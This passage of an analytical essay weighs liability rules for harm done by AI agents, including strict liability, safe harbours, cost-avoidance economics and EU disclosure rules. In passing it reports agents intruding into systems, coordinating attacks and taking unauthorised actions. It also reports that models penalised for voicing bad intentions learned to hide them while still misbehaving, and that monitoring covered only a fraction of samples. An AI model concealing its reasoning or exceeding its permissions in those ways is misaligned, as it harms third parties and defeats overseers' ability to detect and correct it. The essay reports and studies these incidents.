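That reply assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefit to society and $2 billion of expected harm, and the developer keeps $1 billion of the benefit as profit. Releasing the model would leave society $8 billion better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion. It could raise its prices, but many people who gain from a medical discovery, for example, never pay the company whose model helped make it.

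This is a good objection to relying on strict liability alone. A government could subsidise models whose benefits spread widely, and taxpayers would share the cost. If developers are exempt from liability instead, the victims in effect provide a $2 billion subsidy, whether or not they can afford it.

### Open-weight developers

Strict liability is hardest on developers that release open-weight models. They cannot monitor, switch off or repair copies already on other people's computers. They often charge nothing for the models, so they have no revenue from users to cover the losses.

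Supporters of strict liability reply that these are the reasons an open release is dangerous. The developer chose to give up control, and the victims had no say. A developer that pays only for harm it could have prevented after release can reduce its liability by making the model impossible to recall.

The institute's bill compromises by making an open-weight developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. It sets no such time limit for models that stay under the developer's control. A downloaded copy that can help make a weapon will still be dangerous after five years, even though the model may by then be weak compared with its rivals.

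The exemptions create a stranger result when another firm alters the model. Suppose a small firm downloads a model, removes its safeguards and offers the altered version to the public, and someone uses it to shut down a power grid. The bill does not make the small firm liable, because it is not a frontier developer, but the original developer could owe the victims full compensation. The victims could sue the small firm for negligence, but it probably could not pay much. The bill would make more sense if it let the original developer recover a share from anyone who deliberately removed the safeguards, even if the victims could still claim the full amount from the developer.

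### AI and blasting

Critics argue that a rule made for blasting does not suit AI. When a builder uses dynamite, the builder and its customers get most of the benefit while the neighbours bear the risk, but many people hurt by AI will also have benefited from it. Everyone also agrees on what dynamite does, whereas experts disagree about whether the worst AI disasters are likely.

The point about benefits is weaker than it seems. Even if the toy-maker uses AI to design its toys, that is no reason for it to pay for damage caused by somebody else's agent. Courts also make blasters pay for the damage they cause, even though everyone uses the roads and tunnels that blasting has built.

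Ordinary strict liability does not require a court to predict whether the disputed risks will materialise, because the developer pays only after harm has happened. If the sceptics are right that catastrophes will not occur, developers will owe nothing for them. This argument does not work for Weil's punitive damages, which charge a developer for a disaster that has not happened and may never happen.

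## The case for relying on existing law or limiting liability

Opponents of new liability rules for AI make two different arguments. The first is that courts can already make AI companies pay under the ordinary law of negligence, contract and consumer protection, so new rules are premature. The second is that open-ended liability would do damage, so the law should give immunity to developers who meet set standards. The first argument depends on developers fearing lawsuits, but people who make the second want to reduce that fear. The first argument alone gives no reason to support immunity, and some of that argument's best-known supporters vocally oppose it.

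### Leaving it to the courts

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026), he urged Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law works better than new rules.

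Negligence law is attractive because it applies to everyone, so it already covers technologies that no legislator has heard of. Judges can work out what care requires as cases arrive. Donald MacPherson won his case against Buick without a statute about cars. Legislators drafting a law this year would have to guess which agents will be dangerous in five years.

Bessent was only partly right when he said the labs were asking for an exemption from liability. Days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes AI companies seeking *antitrust* exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. An antitrust exemption would not stop the toy-maker from suing over its database. Bessent's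 criticism applies better to an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, which OpenAI had previously backed.

People who want existing law enforced may want new law too. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called for enforcement of current laws against AI companies in Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Three weeks later she also asked Congress to help regulate them, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley went further from the White House's position by calling for new AI regulations at a hearing on 30 September.

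Waiting for the courts to develop the law works only if cases reach a judgment. A company that expects to lose has good reason to settle, as Character.AI did, and a settlement sets no precedent for the next victim. Courts must also follow statutes, so they cannot remove the intent requirement from hacking law. In the meantime, the White House has issued warnings. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, but a warning gives victims no legal claim.

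### The FTC chairman and the hammer

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said Congress could consider new powers if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient, but that it should not listen only to established companies about how to regulate them.

Ferguson also objects to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. He compared them to tools and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He thinks audit trails will show that agents which supposedly broke loose "were instructed to go do things and they did it", as quoted in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), a repost of a Townhall article.

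That does not describe the Hugging Face intrusion well, though Ferguson is right that the lack of an order to attack need not excuse OpenAI. But his comparison is little help in deciding whether a developer or a deployer should pay. The person who swings a hammer usually didn't make it, so the comparison suggests that the retailer should pay, even if it was careful and the developer's update caused the trouble.

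The FTC has changed direction on AI more than once. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented because he thought it wrong to penalise a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership the agency set aside its order against Rytr, and Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* found that it had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. Ferguson told senators that the FTC is not a "general AI regulator", according to Mondaq's *FTC oversight hearing*. But since the summer's break-ins, the agency has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

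Even vigorous FTC enforcement would be a poor substitute for a lawsuit by the victim. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision narrowed the agency's power to recover money for victims. The toy-maker would still need its own negligence claim to get back its $50,000.

### Dean Ball's proposals

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has supported versions of both views. In an early 2025 essay on his site, Hyperdimensional, he warned that tort liability (liability for wrongs outside contract) could bring the growth of American software to "a dramatic halt". Software companies have long used standard contracts to disclaim responsibility for what their products do. Ball would keep that protection for traditional software, but he doubted it could or should last for AI. He thought the riskiest course was to beg lawmakers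 to leave developers alone, because judges could impose strict liability without any legislature voting for it.

His first alternative was a central regulator, either a public agency like the one that approves medicines or a private body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers that accepted its rules would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, or at least a firm cap on what they could owe. The second was a set of best practices written by companies or a standards body. Developers that followed them would get the same protection, and those that didn't could still sell their products and rely on insurance if sued.

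Ball's most unusual idea was to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use of an agent. Teams of AI actuaries would estimate the risk, and the developer might offer generous coverage for losses to a florist but much less to a hospital. Developers that joined the system would be immune from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could include payments to injured third parties.

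A reader's comment under the essay pointed out that contracts can divide losses between a developer and its customer, but a bystander has agreed to nothing. If the retailer and the developer set aside $20,000 for anyone their agent injured, the toy-maker would be $30,000 short under terms it never saw. Without the shield, it could sue for the rest. Minimum terms could solve this by requiring full compensation, but the developer would then face close to the same liability it joined the system to avoid.

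Ball's later draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is quite different and contains no liability shield, so it does not support citing him as an advocate of immunity. In its opening findings, Ball prefers tort law to "static regulations or licensure". Courts would consider who had material control of a system and whether the developer had released the model's weights or kept it on its own servers. But the draft expressly creates no new claim or defence and leaves the burden of proof unchanged.

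The draft would require developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers that make models for children, or that have at least 25 million monthly users and products minors might use, would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave. A claimant could use either document to show that a developer had not followed its own plans.

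In return, for three years states could not impose new duties on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. These areas do not include catastrophic harm, so the draft would probably not stop a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower safe harbour in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from civil claims over errors that their AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The bill does not appear to have become law.

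| Proposal | What the developer must do | What falls outside the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's regulator | Follow the regulator's technical standards | Left open; protection could be complete or capped |
| Ball's best practices | Follow the practices | Developers that choose not to follow them |
| Ball's contracts | Accept contracts that share the risk, and publish basic facts about the model | Catastrophic harm |
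| RISE Act | Publish the model's test results and intended behaviour, explain its known limits to professionals, and update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly found serious failure | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, and use outside professional services |

Lummis's bill makes most sense for advice that a professional can check. A lawyer knows that a chatbot may invent a court case, has a duty to look it up, and usually carries insurance against mistakes. But if a program misses a tumour that even a careful radiologist would have missed, the radiologist is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. The bill's reasoning applies even less well to an agent that acts before the professional has seen its work. The bill would not protect the developer from a claim by the toy-maker, because a shopkeeper clearing a backlog of refunds is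 not a learned professional.

### Industries with and without protection

Ball supports limiting liability by citing Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media, all of which grew with some legal protection. These examples show that protected industries can thrive, but not that they needed the protection. The American car industry kept growing after MacPherson v. Buick widened manufacturers' liability in 1916. It made about 1.5 million passenger cars that year and about 4.5 million in 1929.

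The rocket example also supports paying bystanders. American law requires launch companies to carry up to $500 million of insurance against third parties' claims, and provides for the government to cover part of any larger loss. The companies and their customers give up claims against one another, but somebody whose house is hit by debris can still claim compensation.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that the AI LEAD Act would weaken America's lead in AI by making companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools." It doesn't estimate the cost, and its criticism also covers safeguards such as asking for confirmation before an agent deletes a database.

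Light aircraft provide better evidence that liability can shrink an industry. American manufacturers delivered 17,811 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. But the industry delivered only 2,816 planes in 2000, less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, so liability was probably not the main reason for the collapse. Expensive fuel and a glut of used planes had also hurt sales.

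### The childhood vaccine scheme

The strongest precedent for limiting liability comes from the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the US Supreme Court, manufacturers faced nine product-liability suits over it between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. By 1986 it was setting aside about $8 of the $11.40 price of each dose for liability.

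Most of these suits alleged that the whooping-cough component had caused permanent brain damage. Researchers have since largely rejected that claim, so lawsuits were driving a valuable product off the market mainly over an injury it probably did not cause.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988 injured people have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before suing. They do not have to show that anyone was careless. If a listed injury appears within a set period after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. The programme pays awards from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims.

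Applicants who are unhappy with the result can still sue over manufacturing mistakes and some inadequate warnings, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot claim a vaccine's design was defective. Lawsuits against manufacturers became rare and the remaining supply survived. Several childhood vaccines ran short again in 2001 and 2002, but liability was no longer the main problem.

The scheme has not compensated every victim generously. Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised the cap, although inflation has since cut its value by about two-thirds. The scheme has dismissed more claims than it has paid.

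Vaccine makers got their protection along with a licensing system and a fund for the injured. The RISE Act copies the protection but includes neither the licensing system nor the fund. A similar fund for victims of AI agents could be financed by a small charge on each agent's use, and the toy-maker might collect its $50,000 without having to prove a defect. The list of covered injuries would be hard to write, because doctors can list the known reactions to a vaccine, but an agent with a password can cause almost any kind of loss. There is also no comparable emergency, since no major AI developer appears to have left the market because of lawsuits.

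### When the standard falls behind

A safe harbour fixes the standard of care when it is written. American courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing radio warnings of the storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two tugs responsible. If a safe harbour based on common practice had protected the tug owners, the cargo owners would have borne the loss.

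AI standards could become outdated much faster. A checklist written in early 2026 would probably not have told developers to look for hundreds of test agents coordinating an attack through an improvised message board, but by August that would have been an obvious item to include. The RISE Act's 30-day rule would require a developer to disclose such a failure, but disclosure alone would not fix it.

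A safe harbour would also change the developer's financial incentive. Suppose a developer that meets the official standard discovers a $1 million repair that would prevent 100 losses like the toy-maker's, totalling $5 million. Under negligence law, skipping the repair would probably be careless, and the developer could owe the full $5 million. Under a safe harbour, the developer would save $1 million by skipping the repair, and the 100 victims would bear the $5 million in losses.

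Ball concedes that regulators can become too close to the companies they supervise, but he also worries that courts will gradually widen any standard lawmakers set. A weaker form of protection would address some of his concern. American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. Under that approach, a developer that followed good published standards would win many negligence cases but could still lose if it knew of a cheap fix and did not make it.

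## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

If a developer skips a $1 million repair that would have prevented $5 million in losses, society is $4 million worse off, whether or not the victims are compensated. Much of the dispute over AI liability is about which rule would best prevent such waste. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as it fairly can. By that measure, spending $5 million on a safeguard that prevents $1 million in losses is also wasteful.

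### The least-cost avoider

One way to pursue Calabresi's goal is to charge the loss to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That party will then prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than paying for it. The law professor Maarten Herbosch, in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), thinks the least-cost avoider is generally the developer, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices.

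The economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. If so, only the one that can do so more cheaply should act, and a second safeguard would waste money. The retailer might have protected the toy-maker's database on its own by confining its agent to the refund system. But many safeguards for AI agents only make an accident less likely, and two imperfect safeguards may be better than one.

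### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, who decided the case of the tugs without radios, later wrote the best-known test of whether a precaution is worth its cost. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbour carelessly adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*. The barge broke loose, struck a tanker's propeller, began to leak and sank with its cargo of flour. Nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the evening before.

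Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than the expected loss, which is P multiplied by L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare B with how much the precautions reduce the expected loss.

Hand's court divided liability among several parties rather than looking for a single least-cost avoider. The bargee could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so its owner recovered in full for the collision damage. But the bargee could have called for help in time to keep the barge afloat, so the owner and the two companies responsible for the lines each bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

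Critics who put fairness first object that the formula lets people endanger others whenever a safeguard costs more than the loss it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $60,000 and reduces the expected loss by $50,000, a developer can leave it out without being negligent, and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability partly answers this objection. The developer would still leave the safeguard out but would have to pay for the accidents.

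### Two safeguards for one accident

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million accident to a third party. The developer can cut that chance to 5% by spending $20,000 on better training. The deployer can instead cut it to 6% by spending $10,000 on supervision. Using both safeguards cuts it to 3%. The last column of the table shows what happens if 1,000 deployments share the developer's cost.

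| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss | Total | Total per deployment if 1,000 share the developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's only | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $50,020 |
| Deployer's only | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $40,020 |

With a single deployment, the total cost is $70,000 whether only the developer or only the deployer adds a safeguard, so neither is the least-cost avoider. The total is lowest with both safeguards. Each passes the Hand test even when the other is already in place, because the developer's $20,000 safeguard reduces the expected loss by a further $30,000 and the deployer's $10,000 safeguard reduces it by a further $20,000.

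If the developer must pay for every accident, however careless the deployer was, the developer buys its safeguard to cut its costs from $100,000 to $70,000. The deployer owes nothing either way, so it does not spend $10,000 on its safeguard. If only the deployer must pay, it buys its safeguard and the developer does not. Under either rule, only one party buys a safeguard, and the total cost is $10,000 more than necessary.

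Even if the developer and deployer split every loss equally, the developer has no financial reason to add its safeguard once the deployer is supervising the agent. The safeguard would cost the developer $20,000 and reduce losses by $30,000, but the developer would save only half of that, $15,000.

A better rule makes the developer strictly liable but gives it a defence if the deployer was careless, in which case the deployer pays the victim. Taking care costs the deployer $10,000, which is less than the expected bill of at least $50,000 it faces if it is careless. The developer then expects to pay for any accident that still happens. Its costs are $60,000 without its safeguard and $50,000 with it, so it buys the safeguard. Card networks apply a similar rule when they shift a fraud loss to a party that skipped a security measure.

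The defence assumes that the deployer can pay, because a careless deployer with no money would leave the victim uncompensated.

Other rules can also produce both safeguards. Making the deployer strictly liable unless the developer was careless works equally well with these numbers. A rule that divides the loss by fault also works, since a party that takes proper care then pays nothing if the other was careless. Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault for some discrimination claims over automated decisions.

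These rules require a court to judge different things. Shavell notes that when both sides can reduce the risk, a court must work out the right level of care for at least one of them. A court can more easily judge whether a shop left an agent alone all weekend than whether a laboratory trained a model well enough, which is a good reason to make the developer strictly liable and examine the deployer's conduct, rather than the reverse.

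### A safeguard shared by 1,000 deployments

The developer and deployer are no longer tied if the developer's safeguard protects 1,000 deployments with the same risk. The safeguard's $20,000 cost comes to $20 per deployment, while every deployer still has to spend $10,000 on its own supervision. If a law could make only one party liable, that party should be the developer.

The deployers' safeguards would still be worth having, because each costs $10,000 and prevents a further $20,000 in expected losses. Leaving them out would mean a net loss of $10 million across the 1,000 deployments, compared with almost $30 million for leaving out the developer's.

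Sharing the cost can also justify much more expensive research. No single retailer would spend $20 million on a training method that saved each careful deployer $30,000, but the method would be worthwhile if its cost were shared, because it would come to $20,000 per deployment.

The argument for making the developer pay is weaker when the danger comes from one customer's circumstances. A developer can train its model not to use passwords it happens to find, but the developer cannot search every customer's old emails for passwords.

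### How carefully and how much

Liability rules also affect how often people do risky things. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers who take proper care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence law, careful drivers owe nothing, so fares do not include the cost of those accidents. Passengers take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents, and people take fewer rides.

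The same thing can happen with agents. Even with both safeguards, each deployment in the example causes an expected $30,000 of harm. Suppose a deployment earns the retailer $25,000 before the $10,000 cost of supervision. Under negligence law the retailer goes ahead and makes $15,000, although third parties lose twice that on average. Under strict liability, running the agent would not be worthwhile.

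This difference matters more for agents than for taxis because a business can start fifty copies of an agent in an afternoon. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that driving ten times as far makes an accident roughly ten times as likely. Weil wants strict liability to influence choices such as how many copies a business runs.

If the developer pays for the harm, it can pass the expected loss on to deployers through its prices, as the taxi drivers do. But Tsoy (2026) points out in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that a fee for each unit of text a model processes discourages extra use, whereas a flat subscription does not. A retailer on a flat subscription would have no reason to run fewer agents, even if the subscription price covered the expected cost of every accident.

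### Bargaining between developer and deployer

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs little, people will reach the same efficient result whichever of them is legally liable. Suppose only the deployer has to pay for harm, and it already supervises its agent. The developer's safeguard would save the deployer another $30,000 and costs the developer $20,000 to provide, so both companies gain if the deployer buys it for $25,000. If only the developer has to pay for harm, the companies still end up with both safeguards, because the developer can offer a $15,000 discount to a deployer that supervises its agent. The supervision costs the deployer $10,000 and saves the developer $20,000.

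Nguyen and colleagues left the division of liability between developer and deployer out of their jury study, partly because both are likely to be companies, which can settle their shares by contract before an accident or by negotiation afterwards. Under an indemnity, for example, the victim can sue one company and the other pays.

But bargaining is often expensive. The retailer cannot check how well the developer trained its model, and the developer cannot see whether the retailer is monitoring the agent. Herbosch adds that experiments have not supported Coase's theory well, and that neither side can easily price the risks of an unpredictable system.

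Even when the developer and deployer do bargain, the developer may not recover what it spends on safety. In Tsoy's model, one developer invests in safety and then negotiates fees with several competing customers. It may invest too little because the customers keep part of the benefit. In the example with one deployment, if the developer could charge only half of the $30,000 its safeguard saves the deployer, it would spend $20,000 and receive $15,000. Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is liable for accidents. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

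Coase's argument also holds only if the two companies expect to pay for the whole harm. Suppose victims collect in only one case out of five. With no safeguards, the companies together expect to pay $20,000. The deployer's safeguard would reduce that payment to $12,000 but cost $10,000, raising their joint costs to $22,000. Both safeguards would raise their joint costs to $36,000. Even if they bargained perfectly, the companies would therefore buy neither safeguard, although buying both would save society $40,000.

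The toy-maker would gladly have paid something towards the safeguards, but it could not join the bargain because it did not know the agent existed.

### Pressure on the deployer

Supporters of deployer liability can reply that deployers who have to pay will demand safer models, but economic models only partly support this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model. It finds that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product *less* safe, because the developer can cut its own spending and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. Suitable standards for both made the product safer.

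Tsoy found no such backfiring effect in a model with competing customers, and attributed the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Both models are about minimum standards, so they are indirect evidence about liability.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who use a tool that works less well for some patients, and who are liable if they rely on it and treat those patients inappropriately. As liability rises, doctors can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and then back to overusing it, because the developer redesigns the tool in response. Deployer liability can therefore influence developers, but not always in the way a legislator intended.

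### People who chose the agent and people who did not

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch would treat a business that chose to rely on an agent differently from an outsider whom the agent harms. One example is a client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer. If the client understands the risks, they can decide how far to trust the tool, and better tools will attract more customers. The developer then mainly needs a reason to be honest about the tool's limits.

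Customers rarely know enough for this to work. Shavell's 1980 article describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which ones are clean. Restaurants could not charge more for better hygiene, so they would not spend more on it. Businesses choosing between AI agents are often in a similar position, and Herbosch accepts that developers cannot warn them about behaviour the developers cannot predict. For complex systems such as self-driving cars, Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for the developer, reduced if the deployer was careless.

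Outsiders have a stronger claim. A cyclist hit by a partly automated car did not choose the software and could not have known it was there, so making the cyclist bear the loss would not help prevent such crashes. Herbosch would let outsiders claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer would not be strictly liable, but the more it knew about the agent, the more care it would have to take. If the developer had warned the retailer that the agent tried passwords it came across, the retailer would owe a larger share of the toy-maker's loss.

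This encourages developers to share what they know, but also to give their customers too many warnings. Courts could limit that by counting only warnings that a business of the deployer's size could realistically act on. Herbosch also supports subsidies or insurance schemes for agents whose benefits spread widely.

### Who controls which safeguards

The companies and the victim can each do different things to prevent an accident:

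- The developer controls the model's training and testing, the warnings it gives customers and, for a model it hosts, updates and monitoring.
- The integrator chooses which tools the agent can use, which actions need confirmation and what the logs record.
- The deployer sets the task and permissions, decides who approves the agent's actions, and can check the logs and stop the agent.
- The third party can keep backups, protect its passwords and watch for intruders, but it has no control over the agent.

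Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents to see which controls failed. They give developers the main responsibility for prevention in most of their categories, but stress that this does not settle legal liability. They also warn that being able to stop an attack does not by itself give a victim a duty to do so.

Some controls clearly help. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an OpenAI finding that the safeguards in its products reduced misbehaviour about a hundredfold. Anthropic found that one model attacked significantly less often when it had cues that its target was off limits. Each result comes from several measures combined in one setting, so neither shows how well a particular safeguard works.

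Other controls failed or only partly worked. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, some agents took unauthorised actions even when their instructions were correct. A human maintainer of a software project refused to accept one agent's malicious code. This is encouraging evidence for human approval, but a maintainer reviewing a stranger's code is probably more careful than an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day. When researchers penalised models during training for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide those intentions and continued to misbehave.

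Most of this evidence comes from tests by AI laboratories and evaluators, so it is of little use for judging how well an ordinary shop can supervise an agent. The case for making deployers share the loss depends on how well they can supervise. If a deployer spent $10,000 on supervision and that cut the chance of an accident only from 10% to 9%, the supervision would save no more than it cost.

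## Whether victims can prove a claim and get paid

Liability rules encourage companies to take care only if the companies expect victims to enforce them. The toy-maker whose database the retailer's agent wiped has to find out whose agent it was, get the records, prove fault or a defect, prove that this caused the loss, and collect the $50,000. If it had an independent 80% chance of success at each of these five steps, it would have about a 33% chance of collecting, and its claim would be worth about $16,400 before legal costs.

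### Finding out whose agent it was

The toy-maker's own logs probably record only a login with a valid password from a rented server. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, calls this problem invisibility, because people may not know that an agent was involved, let alone who was running it.

The cloud company that owns the server knows who rented it, but will not normally tell a stranger. In the United States, the toy-maker can often sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the cloud company for the name. In England, it can ask a court for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which requires a business innocently mixed up in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. Either route may identify only the integrator, which rents servers for all its customers. The toy-maker would then have to ask the integrator which customer was using the server.

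### Getting the logs

The agent's logs could show that it found the password in an old email and what the retailer had told it to do, but the developer may not have them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores business customers' data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get "zero data retention" on two of the company's models. Businesses have good privacy reasons to want these arrangements, but they could leave the only copy of the evidence with the retailer, which may have the most to lose from disclosing it.

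A developer that does have records may have promised to keep them confidential. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, treat a customer's content as the customer's confidential information. A developer that had made a similar promise to the retailer would probably wait for a court order before giving the toy-maker anything.

American courts give both sides broad access to each other's documents once a case begins, and can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. The toy-maker should send the retailer a similar request as soon as it can, but it must first identify the retailer, which may have routinely deleted the logs by then.

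Even complete logs may not be enough to explain what happened. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing exactly what the agent had done and why was not straightforward.

### Proving fault and causation

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The toy-maker could show this fairly easily against the retailer, but to show it against the developer, it would need internal test results and an expert to interpret them. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own legal costs, so the toy-maker could spend $60,000 to win $50,000.

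Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may not need to examine the software. The toy-maker could argue that refund agents do not erase strangers' databases unless somebody has been careless, but this does not show who was careless.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1944. A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him sue all of them and required them to explain what had happened. The toy-maker could ask for the same treatment, because it also could not see what the three companies did. But the doctors and nurses had all been responsible for an unconscious patient, and courts have been reluctant to extend the rule to defendants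 with no such relationship to the victim.

The toy-maker must also prove that the retailer's carelessness caused the loss. The retailer might admit that it left the agent unsupervised but argue that an employee on duty could not have stopped it, because the agent wiped the database in four seconds. The toy-maker would have a stronger claim that the retailer gave the agent too much access, because an agent confined to the refund system could not have reached the database.

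### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes several of these steps easier, though only for individuals. Suppose the agent had wiped a family's photographs instead of the toy-maker's records. If the family presented enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the court would have to order the defendant under Article 9 to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile existing records into a usable document.

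The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 lets it rely on presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the family suffered;
- or an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

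If the family proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If the family still faces excessive difficulties in proving its case after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, it only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whichever of these is in dispute. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

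This would help most when a developer has the evidence but does not want to share it. It would help less if the developer never had any logs, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Logs in a cloud account that the retailer controls may not be covered, in which case the family would have to rely on national rules to get them.

### The AI Liability Directive

The toy-maker could have relied on a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. For high-risk systems, courts could have ordered developers and deployers to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

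The proposal would also have helped the toy-maker prove causation. Suppose the toy-maker proved that the retailer had breached a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the agent's action caused the loss. If the breach had probably influenced the agent's action, the court could have presumed a causal link between them. But a refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure rule would not have applied at all. The proposal would not have made the retailer or anyone else strictly liable.

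The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so that October. Incidents involving AI agents have since renewed interest in the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who have pointed to gaps in the law. Voss had led the parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Even if she is right about prevention, the act does not provide compensation for victims.

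### When one defendant is bankrupt

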